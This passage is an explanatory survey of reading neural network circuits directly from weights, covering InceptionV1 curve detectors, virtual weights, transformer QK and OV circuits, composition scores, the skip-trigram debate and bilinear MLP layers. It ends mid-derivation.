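# Reading Neural Network Circuits from Weights Instead of Activations

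## What weights can show, and how to read them in an image network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm inside a trained network, including what intermediate quantities it computes and how each follows from the ones before. Most of their methods involve running the network on example inputs and studying the values that appear inside. A smaller body of work tries to read the algorithm directly from the weights, somewhat as a programmer can read source code without running it. The first sustained attempt examined a network that classifies photographs. Later work on language models adopted its vocabulary and faced several of the same difficulties.

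### Weights, activations and attributions

A neuron (a single unit of a network) that responds to cars might have two inputs, one from a neuron that responds to wheels and one from a neuron that responds to fur. It multiplies the wheel input by 2 and the fur input by −3, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. That last step is called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

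car = ReLU(2 × wheel − 3 × fur)

The numbers 2 and −3 are weights, which were fixed by training and are the same for every photograph. If the wheel neuron has the value 1.5 and the fur neuron 0 for a photograph of a street, the car neuron has the value 3. These three values are activations, and they belong to that one photograph. An attribution divides the credit for a result on one photograph among its causes. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by its weight, which gives 3 to wheels and 0 to fur.

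If there is a dog beside the car, fur rises to 1 and the sum is 3 − 3 = 0, so the car neuron doesn't fire. Someone who had only used street scenes without dogs would have found a fur attribution of zero every time, and might well have concluded that fur doesn't affect the neuron, even though the weight was −3 throughout. But the weight doesn't show whether wheels and fur ever appear together in real photographs. Researchers read weights in the hope of finding an input-independent description, which is one that holds whatever input the network receives.

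### Features, circuits and the two kinds of network

The image network is InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014 with roughly 10,000 neurons. In 2020 the online journal Distill began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles whose contributors proposed to study the network neuron by neuron. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, either by one neuron or by a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons in a layer. It defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation.

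Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and this makes their weights harder to read. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues proposed that this happens because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap also adds spurious weights, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard as a central obstacle to explaining a model beyond single examples.

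InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image. In this literature, "a neuron" therefore means a detector that repeats across the whole image. Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token embedding turns each token into a vector. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. An attention head copies information from one position's stream into another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works within a single position. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function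 to each resulting neuron, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. Finally, the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

### The case for going to the weights

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares studying a network's weights to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the assembly instructions and are ultimately what one wants to understand. The paper also draws a comparison with neuroscience, where researchers work hard to map connectomes, the wiring diagrams of brains. A finished connectome shows only which neurons connect, and learning whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly, would be a large further step. People who study artificial networks already have all of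 this information, and Voss and colleagues were surprised by how seldom anyone examined it. Aggregate statistics and pictures of first-layer weights were common, but mapping the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms was, as far as they knew, new to the Circuits project.

The argument that weight-based understanding will survive a change of inputs came later than these two comparisons, mostly from Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Olah starts from the volume of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by surveying its behaviour point by point. Considering only realistic inputs doesn't remove the difficulty, because they have a great many dimensions too. For example, an arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side. Programmers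 get round the same difficulty with ordinary software because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's parameters are also finite, even when there are hundreds of billions of them.

The motive for reading weights is safety. In comments on the Alignment Forum, Olah wrote that the fundamental question is whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those anyone has studied. He was more worried about an explanation that holds on a narrow set of data and breaks elsewhere than about a global explanation with gaps. This concern came partly from a casual look at how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions. Interesting patterns appeared at once, but the explanation failed on the full range of training text because the components were also doing other things, and often those were their main role. The example shows the risk of relying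 on narrow data, though broader data, rather than a reading of the weights, exposed the mistake. Olah does not propose doing without data, which he compares to traces of a running program that any reverse engineer would want. How far an account of a network can do without data is disputed.

### From one neuron to its labelled inputs

Few people had read the weights, though they are readily available, because a weight means little until one knows what it connects. Olah compares this to the line of code y = x + 5, which is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. First-layer weights in an image network avoid this problem because they connect to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Deeper weights connect to other neurons, which must be understood first. Voss and colleagues add two more obstacles. The interesting interactions are often between neurons in non-adjacent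 layers, and there are far too many weights to look at.

Their procedure starts with a neuron the researcher has already chosen to study. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron, and output neuron. The researcher fixes the output neuron as the chosen one, ranks the input neurons by the size of their weights to it, and keeps those with the largest weights. For each remaining input neuron, the weights form a small two-dimensional grid that the researcher can draw. The numbers in the grid are positive where the input neuron excites the output neuron and negative where it inhibits it.

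Next, the neurons at both ends of a weight need names. The usual tool is feature visualization, which starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise one neuron's activation as far as possible. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the thread, points out that every change to the noise is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the image is evidence of causation, not just correlation. Voss and colleagues treat these images as automatic variable names. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a neuron that fires for photographs of dog heads. The photographs leave open whether it detects the whole head, only the snout, or a fur texture found only on heads. Its visualization contains snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement, which shows that it detects the whole head.

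A name that comes from an optimised image can be wrong. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that a network's builder can deliberately fool feature visualization. It also reports that networks process these images differently from natural ones, which weakens them as evidence about natural images. The Circuits researchers used other evidence as well. For the curve detectors, a family of neurons that respond to curved edges of about 60 pixels' radius at various orientations, Olah and colleagues also checked photographs from the training set, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see one detector's response weaken as its neighbour's grew. All of those checks involve running the network, so although the weights don't depend on the input, the names that make them readable depend a good deal on data.

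Once the neurons have names, a researcher can compare the weight grids for related neurons side by side. Curve detectors give the clearest result. The 5 × 5 grid of weights connecting an early, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation has strong positive values in the shape of the curve, surrounded by values that are small, negative or zero. The later neuron therefore fires when pieces of curve, each running in roughly the right direction, lie along that path. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detectors, so understanding one detector helps a great deal in understanding the others.

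### Factoring the weights

Grids become impractical when a neuron has dozens of important inputs. Often many of those inputs play the same role, and a factorization can merge them.

The standard example is a family of fifteen neurons in one early layer that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or coarse texture on the other, as where a sharp object stands before a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* calls them by that name. The inputs to any one of these neurons fall into two groups. One group excites on the left and inhibits on the right, say, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups recur for every detector in the family, with only the spatial arrangement changing. To confirm it, the researchers applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers by a sum of a few simple products. For detector k, earlier neuron c and position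 p in the grid, the approximation is

W_k(c, p) ≈ H(c) × s_k(p) + L(c) × t_k(p)

The lists H and L record how much each earlier neuron belongs to each group, and all the detectors share them. The grids s_k and t_k give the spatial layout for one detector. H and L must be non-negative but the grids can take either sign, which is why the method is called one-sided.

Feature visualization works on a combination of neurons as well as on a single one. It produces a generic fine texture for H and a coarse one for L. The researchers then fed in synthetic textures of varying fineness, and H responded to the fine ones and L to the coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. So each detector combines two components that have no direction themselves, and its direction comes from where the weights place them.

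Similar pairs of factors turned up in other image networks, which is fairly good evidence that the structure is real and not an artefact of InceptionV1's design. An artefact was plausible because the connection in InceptionV1 passes through a bottleneck, a narrow intermediate layer that squeezes many neurons into a few, and a bottleneck already resembles a factorization. The other networks have no bottleneck at that point. The two factors do not account for every input, however. One earlier neuron responds to contrasts of texture and has a spatial structure of its own that they do not describe, although its weights make it look like just another fine-texture input.

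### Multiplying through a layer

Bottlenecks cause a further problem. Because they compress so much, their neurons are often polysemantic, and it helps to skip over them and ask how the wider layer before the bottleneck affects the layer after it. For that one multiplies the two weight matrices together. If W₁ leads into the middle layer and W₂ leads out of it, the effective connection from input j to output i is

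V(i, j) = Σₖ W₂(i, k) × W₁(k, j)

that is, the sum over every route from j to i of the product of the two weights along it. Voss and colleagues call these expanded weights. The more common term, virtual weights, comes from Elhage and colleagues, who form the same kind of product in transformers, from the matrix with which one layer writes to the residual stream and the matrix with which a later layer reads from it. Apart from a normalization step, nothing nonlinear stands between those two matrices. An image network generally has a ReLU in the way, and the product ignores it. In practice Voss and colleagues get the numbers by taking gradients through the model after replacing each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one. Even the 5 × 5 curve grids are products of this sort, since the curve detectors sit behind a bottleneck.

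Virtual weights can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in the weights between adjacent layers. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds when the centre of its receptive field is black and white. Its strongest inputs from the previous layer are five neurons that each distinguish black and white from colour, which gives a plausible but rather cluttered explanation. Multiplying the weights back one more layer gives virtual weights, and the eighteen largest together form a simpler pattern, an absence of colour in the centre.

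The trouble comes when the ReLU was doing real work. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concedes that dropping the nonlinearities is not a great approximation of how the model behaves, and defends it as a guide to what would have happened had the neurons in between fired. In the boundary detectors even that guide fails. These neurons respond to the edges of objects, and one of their cues is a change of texture in either direction, fine to coarse or coarse to fine. A strip-down of the case needs one input and two middle neurons. Let x be the amount of fine texture on the left of a window minus the amount on the right. One middle neuron computes ReLU(x) and fires when the left side is finer. The other computes ReLU(−x) and fires when the right side is. The boundary neuron adds them:

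y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The weights into the two ReLUs in the middle layer are 1 and −1, and both weights out are 1. The network therefore computes y = |x|, so x values of 2 and −2 both give a y of 2. But the virtual weight from x to y is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, the value one would expect if x had no effect on y. Replacing each ReLU with a straight line of slope one half, for instance, doesn't help, because both paths shrink by the same factor and still cancel.

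Something very similar happens in InceptionV1. Voss and colleagues trace a fine-texture neuron that strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors, which in turn strongly excite a vertical boundary detector. The weights show this connection clearly when read one layer at a time, but their product, the virtual weights from the texture neuron to the boundary detector, is close to zero.

They list some remedies without developing them. One is to look for the largest gradient that any input could produce between two neurons. Another is to take the gradient on a particular example, or to collect gradients over many examples and factor them into the main cases. In the toy network the gradient is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so either example-based method would find the two cases, given examples of both. But the results would depend on which examples one chose, and using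 weights was supposed to avoid that. Keeping separate totals for positive and negative routes would at least reveal that a zero came from cancellation (+1 and −1 in the toy network), but not when each route is active.

### Small weights, awkward factors and a test by rebuilding

Starting from the largest weights leaves a long tail of small ones that nobody inspects. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much these small weights matter, but that polysemantic neurons suggest it could be a lot. Training networks to have few non-zero weights might avoid the problem, but in 2021 Voss and colleagues considered it speculative to draw conclusions about ordinary networks from such networks.

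Factoring uses more of the weights, but it also has drawbacks. A factor can itself be polysemantic. When the basic method is applied to a boundary detector, it puts fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine inputs into one component, which loses the distinction an analyst most needs. Factors also don't line up with the activation functions. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so there is no simple rule for its effect on mixtures of neurons. Finally, each neuron gets its own factors, and an analyst has to convert them all back into neurons to assemble a picture of the whole model.

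One unusually demanding test counts against these doubts. If the researchers understood how InceptionV1 detects curves, they should be able to build a curve detector without copying its weights. They used a small Python program to set the weights of an empty network by hand, for hundreds of neurons over five layers, as Olah described in the 2020 talk. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the result with the original on artificial curves and found that the hand-made neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the account is sufficient for detecting curves, but weaker evidence that it is complete. The original neurons might also respond to some second, rare stimulus, which a test on artificial curves would not reveal. Olah and colleagues said in 2020 that they could not rule this out, and that the curve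 detectors have many small weights whose role they did not understand.

According to the talk, the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. Polysemantic neurons made up a large part of the rest, and researchers have since questioned whether the neuron was the right unit even where the method had worked best. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of the directions were curve detectors for orientations at which no single neuron responds, filling gaps in the known family. A neuron that fires for curves in two quite different orientations split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover double-curve detector, which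 shrank as Gorton raised the penalty for using many directions at once. Gorton presents these as examples, not a systematic survey. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that the curve neurons all read from a single continuous curve manifold, a low-dimensional region of activation space, which would make the separate detectors samples of one object.

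The weight between two directions is still computed by multiplying the weight matrix by the earlier direction on one side and the later direction on the other. But Gorton's directions come from activations on the ImageNet training photographs, so in that version of the method the units a weight connects depend on data, as well as their names.

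## Reading attention heads from their query-key and output-value matrices

To read InceptionV1, researchers had to approximate every ReLU and use a lot of data to name the neurons each weight connects. Neither problem arises in a small transformer with no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues studied such attention-only models, partly because they had made much less progress on MLP layers, whose nonlinear function prevents the same analysis. In a model with one layer of attention heads, they could multiply the weights together from the input tokens to the output logits. The resulting connections have tokens at both ends, which are already named in the vocabulary.

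### One layer as a sum of paths

Let t_j stand for the token at position j, written as a column of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into the residual-stream vector x_j = W_E t_j. A head multiplies each of these vectors by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position i and the key at position j together give a score:

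score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The softmax function exponentiates the scores of all positions up to i and divides each by the total. The results are attention weights A(i, j), which are positive and sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i:

head output at i = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

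If one applies the unembedding matrix W_U to the stream, substitutes W_E t for x and multiplies out the brackets, the result is

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

where the first sum runs over heads, each with its own W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because it turns a product of layers into a sum of routes from input token to output logit. The derivation leaves out biases, the encoding of position and the variable rescaling in layer normalization.

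The direct path, W_U W_E, predicts the next token from the current one alone. It often holds word pairs that no grammatical rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head adds two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, holds in row B and column A the attention score from a current token B to an earlier token A. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, holds in row C and column A the amount by which the head changes the logit of C as the next token if it attends only to A. With the attention weights fixed at their values on some text, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

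### Skip-trigrams and an error in the weights

To read the two tables together, a researcher picks an earlier token A and finds the largest entries in its QK column, which identify the current tokens B that attend most to A. The largest entries in A's OV column identify the next tokens C that A promotes. Each combination is a skip-trigram, "A ... B C". For example, Elhage and colleagues found "Israel ... K nes", in which "K" and "nes" are pieces of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, as the model splits it.

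Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying, where C is the same token as A or a similar one. A subtler form of copying arises from how the tokenizer handles spaces. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, for example after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and promote "alph".

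The tables also explain a kind of mistake. A head's effect on a skip-trigram has roughly the form f(A, B) × g(A, C), with no factor that depends on B and C together. Suppose one head promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Then "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and "keep" must promote both "mind" and "bay", so the head also promotes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues saw such errors often, and thought the head's benefits to the model probably outweighed them. They did not measure how much the errors hurt the model, and other paths can offset some of the harm. For example, the direct path could lower the logit of "bay" after "in".

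### Summarising billions of entries

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded table has roughly 2.5 billion entries, and a layer of 12 heads has 24 such tables. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where each step is understandable but nobody can hold the whole in mind. Even the largest QK scores can't be compared directly across different current tokens, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. An entry can also be near zero only because another head already performs the same function.

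However, the tables are much simpler than their size suggests. A typical head in these models works in 64 dimensions, so 64 pairs of directions are enough to reproduce either of its tables exactly. Elhage and colleagues hoped to find a decomposition that would make the tables readable, and first tried using eigenvalues to test for copying. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. For example, plural words might promote other plural words and suppress singular ones. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had predominantly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables by hand.

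A head can pass the eigenvalue test without copying every token. For example, the two-token matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (4, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, both positive, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own logit. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 4, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues still used the statistic as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

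Another approach is to test a head's OV table for specific relations between tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, compiled lists of token pairs for 20 relations, such as country and capital, and counted how often the table ranked the second token among the top few for the first. They did this for six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and then ran the models to check the results. In Llama-3.1 8B, the score from the weights correlated at 0.85 with the heads' actual outputs for country and capital, but at only about 0.45 for a work and its location. Removing the heads that scored highest for capitals lowered Pythia 12B's accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models.

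Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o look for a pattern in each head's most prominent mappings, and it described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was much lower in early layers. This is a limit of token tables in deep models, where a head reads a stream that earlier layers have already changed and may write features that don't correspond to any output token. The method also doesn't use the QK circuit, so it describes what a head would write but not when.

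Singular value decomposition (SVD) does not need tokens at both ends. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

where the u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's, and each singular value σₖ gives the strength of its piece. Applied to W_OV, piece k measures how far the stream points along vₖ and writes that amount, times σₖ, along uₖ. Applied to W_QK, it pairs a direction in the current token's stream with one in the earlier token's stream, and the score rises when both are present. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) combines the two, and treats a head as a channel that opens when two tokens match a strong QK pair and the earlier one also matches a strong reading direction of the OV matrix.

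Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, named the directions without running any images through the network. They studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. They decomposed the OV matrix of every head in the last four layers of its image encoder, projected each writing direction into the shared space, and approximated it with a short weighted list of phrases. The algorithm picks phrases that explain the part of the direction not yet covered and are close in meaning to those already picked. For one direction, it picked "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases.

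Gentile and colleagues tested whether the names were right by editing CLIP's weights. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, and CLIP relies too much on the background. Setting the singular values of directions with background-related names to zero raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of directions at random lowered it to 45.1%. A similar attempt to suppress unsafe content barely changed the results for unsafe queries, so not every named concept gives that much control. The method is data-free in that it needs no images, but the names come from a trained text encoder and a ready-made list of concepts. It also covers only the OV matrices, and Gentile and colleagues leave the query-key matrices to future work.

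### When one head feeds another

With a second layer, heads can use each other's output through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to which input of the later head the earlier output enters. Query composition changes what the later head looks for from the current position, and key composition changes how earlier positions appear to it. Value composition changes what it moves once it attends. In this last case the two heads act as one "virtual" head, with OV matrix W_OV² W_OV¹ (the superscripts give the layer). To measure how much a pair of heads compose, Elhage and colleagues take the size of the product of their matrices relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves. For key composition the score is

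‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ × ‖W_OV¹‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Query composition replaces W_QK² with its transpose, and value composition replaces W_QK² with W_OV². They then subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

In the two-layer model they examined, the strong composition was key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token. The later ones are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the name "Dursley" splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", has appeared once, and the text has just reached "D" again:

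1. At the earlier "urs", the previous-token head attended to "D" and wrote information about "D" into the stream.
2. The induction head forms its key at that position partly from this information, so the key there matches "D" although the token is "urs".
3. The query from the second "D" finds the match, and the head attends to "urs".
4. The OV circuit copies, so it raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

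If this account is right, the key-composition term of the QK circuit should match a token with itself and the OV circuit should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads. The check wasn't circular, because Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their large composition scores, which don't imply positive eigenvalues. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

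The composition diagram was wrong because the group's software reordered the factors in long matrix products to save time. Swapping A and B preserves the non-zero eigenvalues of their product but can change its Frobenius norm. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB has norm 0 and BA has norm 1. The reordered calculation measured how far an induction head's query draws on the same directions that the previous-token head writes to, which is narrower than composition. An induction head needs that match, so the diagram showed the expected link very clearly and filtered out most others.

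Olah later reported in a correction that the link to the previous-token head was right, but that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, and that the model had more composition overall than the paper had described. The error was hard to notice because it made the results fit the theory better. It did not undermine the main finding, because the repeated random tokens tested the heads' behaviour without using the score, but no such test supported the claim that the rest of the model was simple.

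The composition score can mislead even when it is computed correctly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that a few directions with large singular values can dominate the score, and that standard preprocessing meant to simplify the weights can change it substantially. They instead measure the overlap between the whole set of directions one head writes to and the whole set another reads from, ignoring how strongly the heads use each direction. In a two-layer model, this measure was large only for the two pairs linking a previous-token head to the top induction head, while the composition score was large for just one of those pairs and noisier elsewhere. However, the new measure counts a direction a head barely uses as much as its main one.

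In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrices into pieces. They studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model in which earlier researchers had identified the heads that complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". In that circuit, "inhibition" heads stop a later "mover" head from copying the repeated name. Scores for how strongly one whole head feeds into another were mostly noise, and pairs known to interact scored no higher than random ones. After the split, one of the 64 pieces of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average piece. Removing the top piece from a single inhibition head usually weakened the inhibition by 7 to 14%. Starting from a known piece, they could recover much of the circuit from the weights.

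However, Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier for the key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, so the method doesn't detect the best-known case of composition in small models when applied to a larger model. The weights also showed which heads were connected but not what the connection was for. When they found that a previously unstudied head was strongly linked to the mover head, they had to run it on text to form a hypothesis about its role.

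### Tokens that compete for attention

Elhage and colleagues wrote that their one-layer models were ensembles of skip-trigrams and that one could read these off the weights without running the model. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that this is false as a mathematical claim. Suppose the only strings in a language are

ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

and the task is to predict the last letter from the first three. The current token is always Q, so a skip-trigram can only add a fixed amount for each earlier letter. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favour T over F. Getting ACQT and BDQT right requires a + c and b + d to be positive, so a + b + c + d is positive. Getting ADQF and BCQF right requires a + d and b + c to be negative, so the same sum is negative. No choice of amounts works, and a constant contribution from Q doesn't help.

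A one-layer model with two heads solves the task easily. Shlegeris gave these scores for attention from Q, together with what each head writes when it attends to a letter:

| Letter | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
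| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

Given ACQ, head 1 has no B to attend to, so it attends to C and writes T. Head 2 attends to A and writes nothing, and the model predicts T. Given BCQ, head 1 attends only to B, head 2 attends to C, and the model predicts F. This depends on the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to 1, so attending to B reduces the attention to C.

Someone listing skip-trigrams would misread both heads. The largest scores belong to letters for which the head writes nothing, and "C ... Q T" in head 1 appears to cancel "C ... Q F" in head 2. Shlegeris concluded that nobody can understand a score without looking at the others. He suggested that a head that predicts related nouns in news articles could also attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing, which would switch it off in code. Someone reading only its noun skip-trigrams would miss this.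 He took the example as a reason to be sceptical in general about understanding models without looking at the data they process.

The example is hand-built, but training can produce the same kind of arrangement. When other researchers trained a one-layer, two-head toy model on a task that depended on pairs of earlier tokens, each head learned a strict ranking of the tokens. A head's attention to one token then implied that no higher-ranked token was present. The evidence for actual language models is weaker. Shlegeris reported only that an informal investigation found skip-trigrams and bigrams a "somewhat but not excellently" accurate description.

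Olah accepted the example, and said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He disagreed about what it implied, and compared the scores to the binding affinities of proteins. Each protein has an affinity, even if another that binds more strongly can block it. Such a system could be described with a table of affinities or a list of which proteins block which in practice. The list is easier to use, but it may fail in unusual conditions, where the table still predicts what will happen. His arithmetic example had raised the same worry about explanations tied to narrow data. Olah also granted that some judgments need data, since calling "keep ... in bay" a bug requires knowing how people write.

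Shlegeris is right about the mathematics, and his example refutes the claim that each parameter is understandable by itself, but it doesn't show that the weights lack the information. The ten scores and the letters each head writes determine the model's output for every string, including strings outside the four. Given CDQ, for instance, both heads split their attention equally and the model favours neither T nor F. Olah's reply is therefore right about what the weights determine, though people may not be able to use them to predict the output. A person can work through the competition by hand with five letters, but with 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048 positions, even a complete table of scores would be very hard to turn into a prediction. Real text may also use only a small part of that table. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) finds that,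 in five language models, attention scores on real text concentrate in fewer singular directions than the QK weights alone would suggest.

Some recent work takes candidate directions from the weights, then runs the model to find out which ones matter. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) decompose each head's QK matrix and run the model once on a prompt. They then remove contributions along the singular directions, recomputing the full softmax each time, until the head no longer attends to the token being studied. For the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 154 connections, down from 639 in an earlier version that replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. The new version also defines the candidates more narrowly, so the softmax doesn't account for all of the improvement. Franco and colleagues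 also show how to keep one QK matrix per head in models with rotary position encoding, which had prevented Merullo and colleagues from computing query and key composition. They move the rotation into the token vectors, so position becomes part of the input. The resulting circuits describe individual prompts, and in GPT-2 small they differ markedly depending on which of the two names comes first.

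## Reading through MLP layers

An attention head's attention weights change with the input, but they only scale its OV matrix, which stays the same. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function sits between the two matrices:

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x)

If f is ReLU, the layer also equals W_out D(x) W_in x, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that fires on input x and a 0 for each neuron that doesn't. For a single input, the product of these three matrices is a matrix of virtual weights. Inputs that activate different sets of neurons give different virtual weights. A layer with thousands of neurons has far too many such sets to list, but leaving D out brings back the cancellation that hid the texture cue in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

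Even the weights into a single neuron can be ambiguous. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. If its bias (a constant added before the ReLU) is 0, it fires when at least one input is 1. If the bias is −1, it fires only when both are 1, so the effect of one input depends on the other. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) give such interactions as a reason it is hard to trace a computation through an MLP layer.

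A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can still be read separately. The dot product of its incoming weights with a token's embedding measures how strongly that token pushes the neuron towards firing. This works best in the first layer, before other layers have changed the stream. The neuron's outgoing weights form a vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Only a normalization step and the unembedding follow the last layer, so multiplying a last-layer neuron's outgoing vector by W_U gives its effect on every token's logit, up to a rescaling.

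Polysemantic neurons make both lists hard to use. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights favour Python keywords and surnames, and its outgoing weights promote a colon and the word "said". The neuron passes on a single number, so it promotes both tokens whenever it fires, and its weights don't pair the keywords with the colon or the surnames with "said". If the model still predicts the right token, other neurons must be correcting the error, and no single neuron's weights contain the rule.

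### Bilinear layers

One way round the obstacle is to build the network from a different kind of layer. Many current language models already use gated layers, which multiply the stream by two matrices, W and V, apply a nonlinear function to one of the results, and then multiply the two results together neuron by neuron. A bilinear layer leaves the nonlinear function out:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Another matrix then carries the result back to the stream. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, and he and the other authors of the bilinear paper worked out how to read them.

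The layer is still nonlinear, but each neuron only adds up products of two inputs. For a neuron whose rows in W and V are w and v,

(w · x)(v · x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢ vⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The numbers wᵢvⱼ form a matrix that gives the weight of every pair of inputs. Stacking the matrices for all the neurons produces a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. This tensor describes the layer exactly and does not depend on the input.

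Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the average of the entries (i, j) and (j, i) affects the output, so one can replace each matrix with its symmetric part. To study one output direction, such as the direction that raises the logit of the digit 5, a researcher adds up the neurons' matrices in the proportions in which they contribute to it. The result is a symmetric matrix Q, and every symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λₖ and perpendicular eigenvectors eₖ. The output in the chosen direction is then

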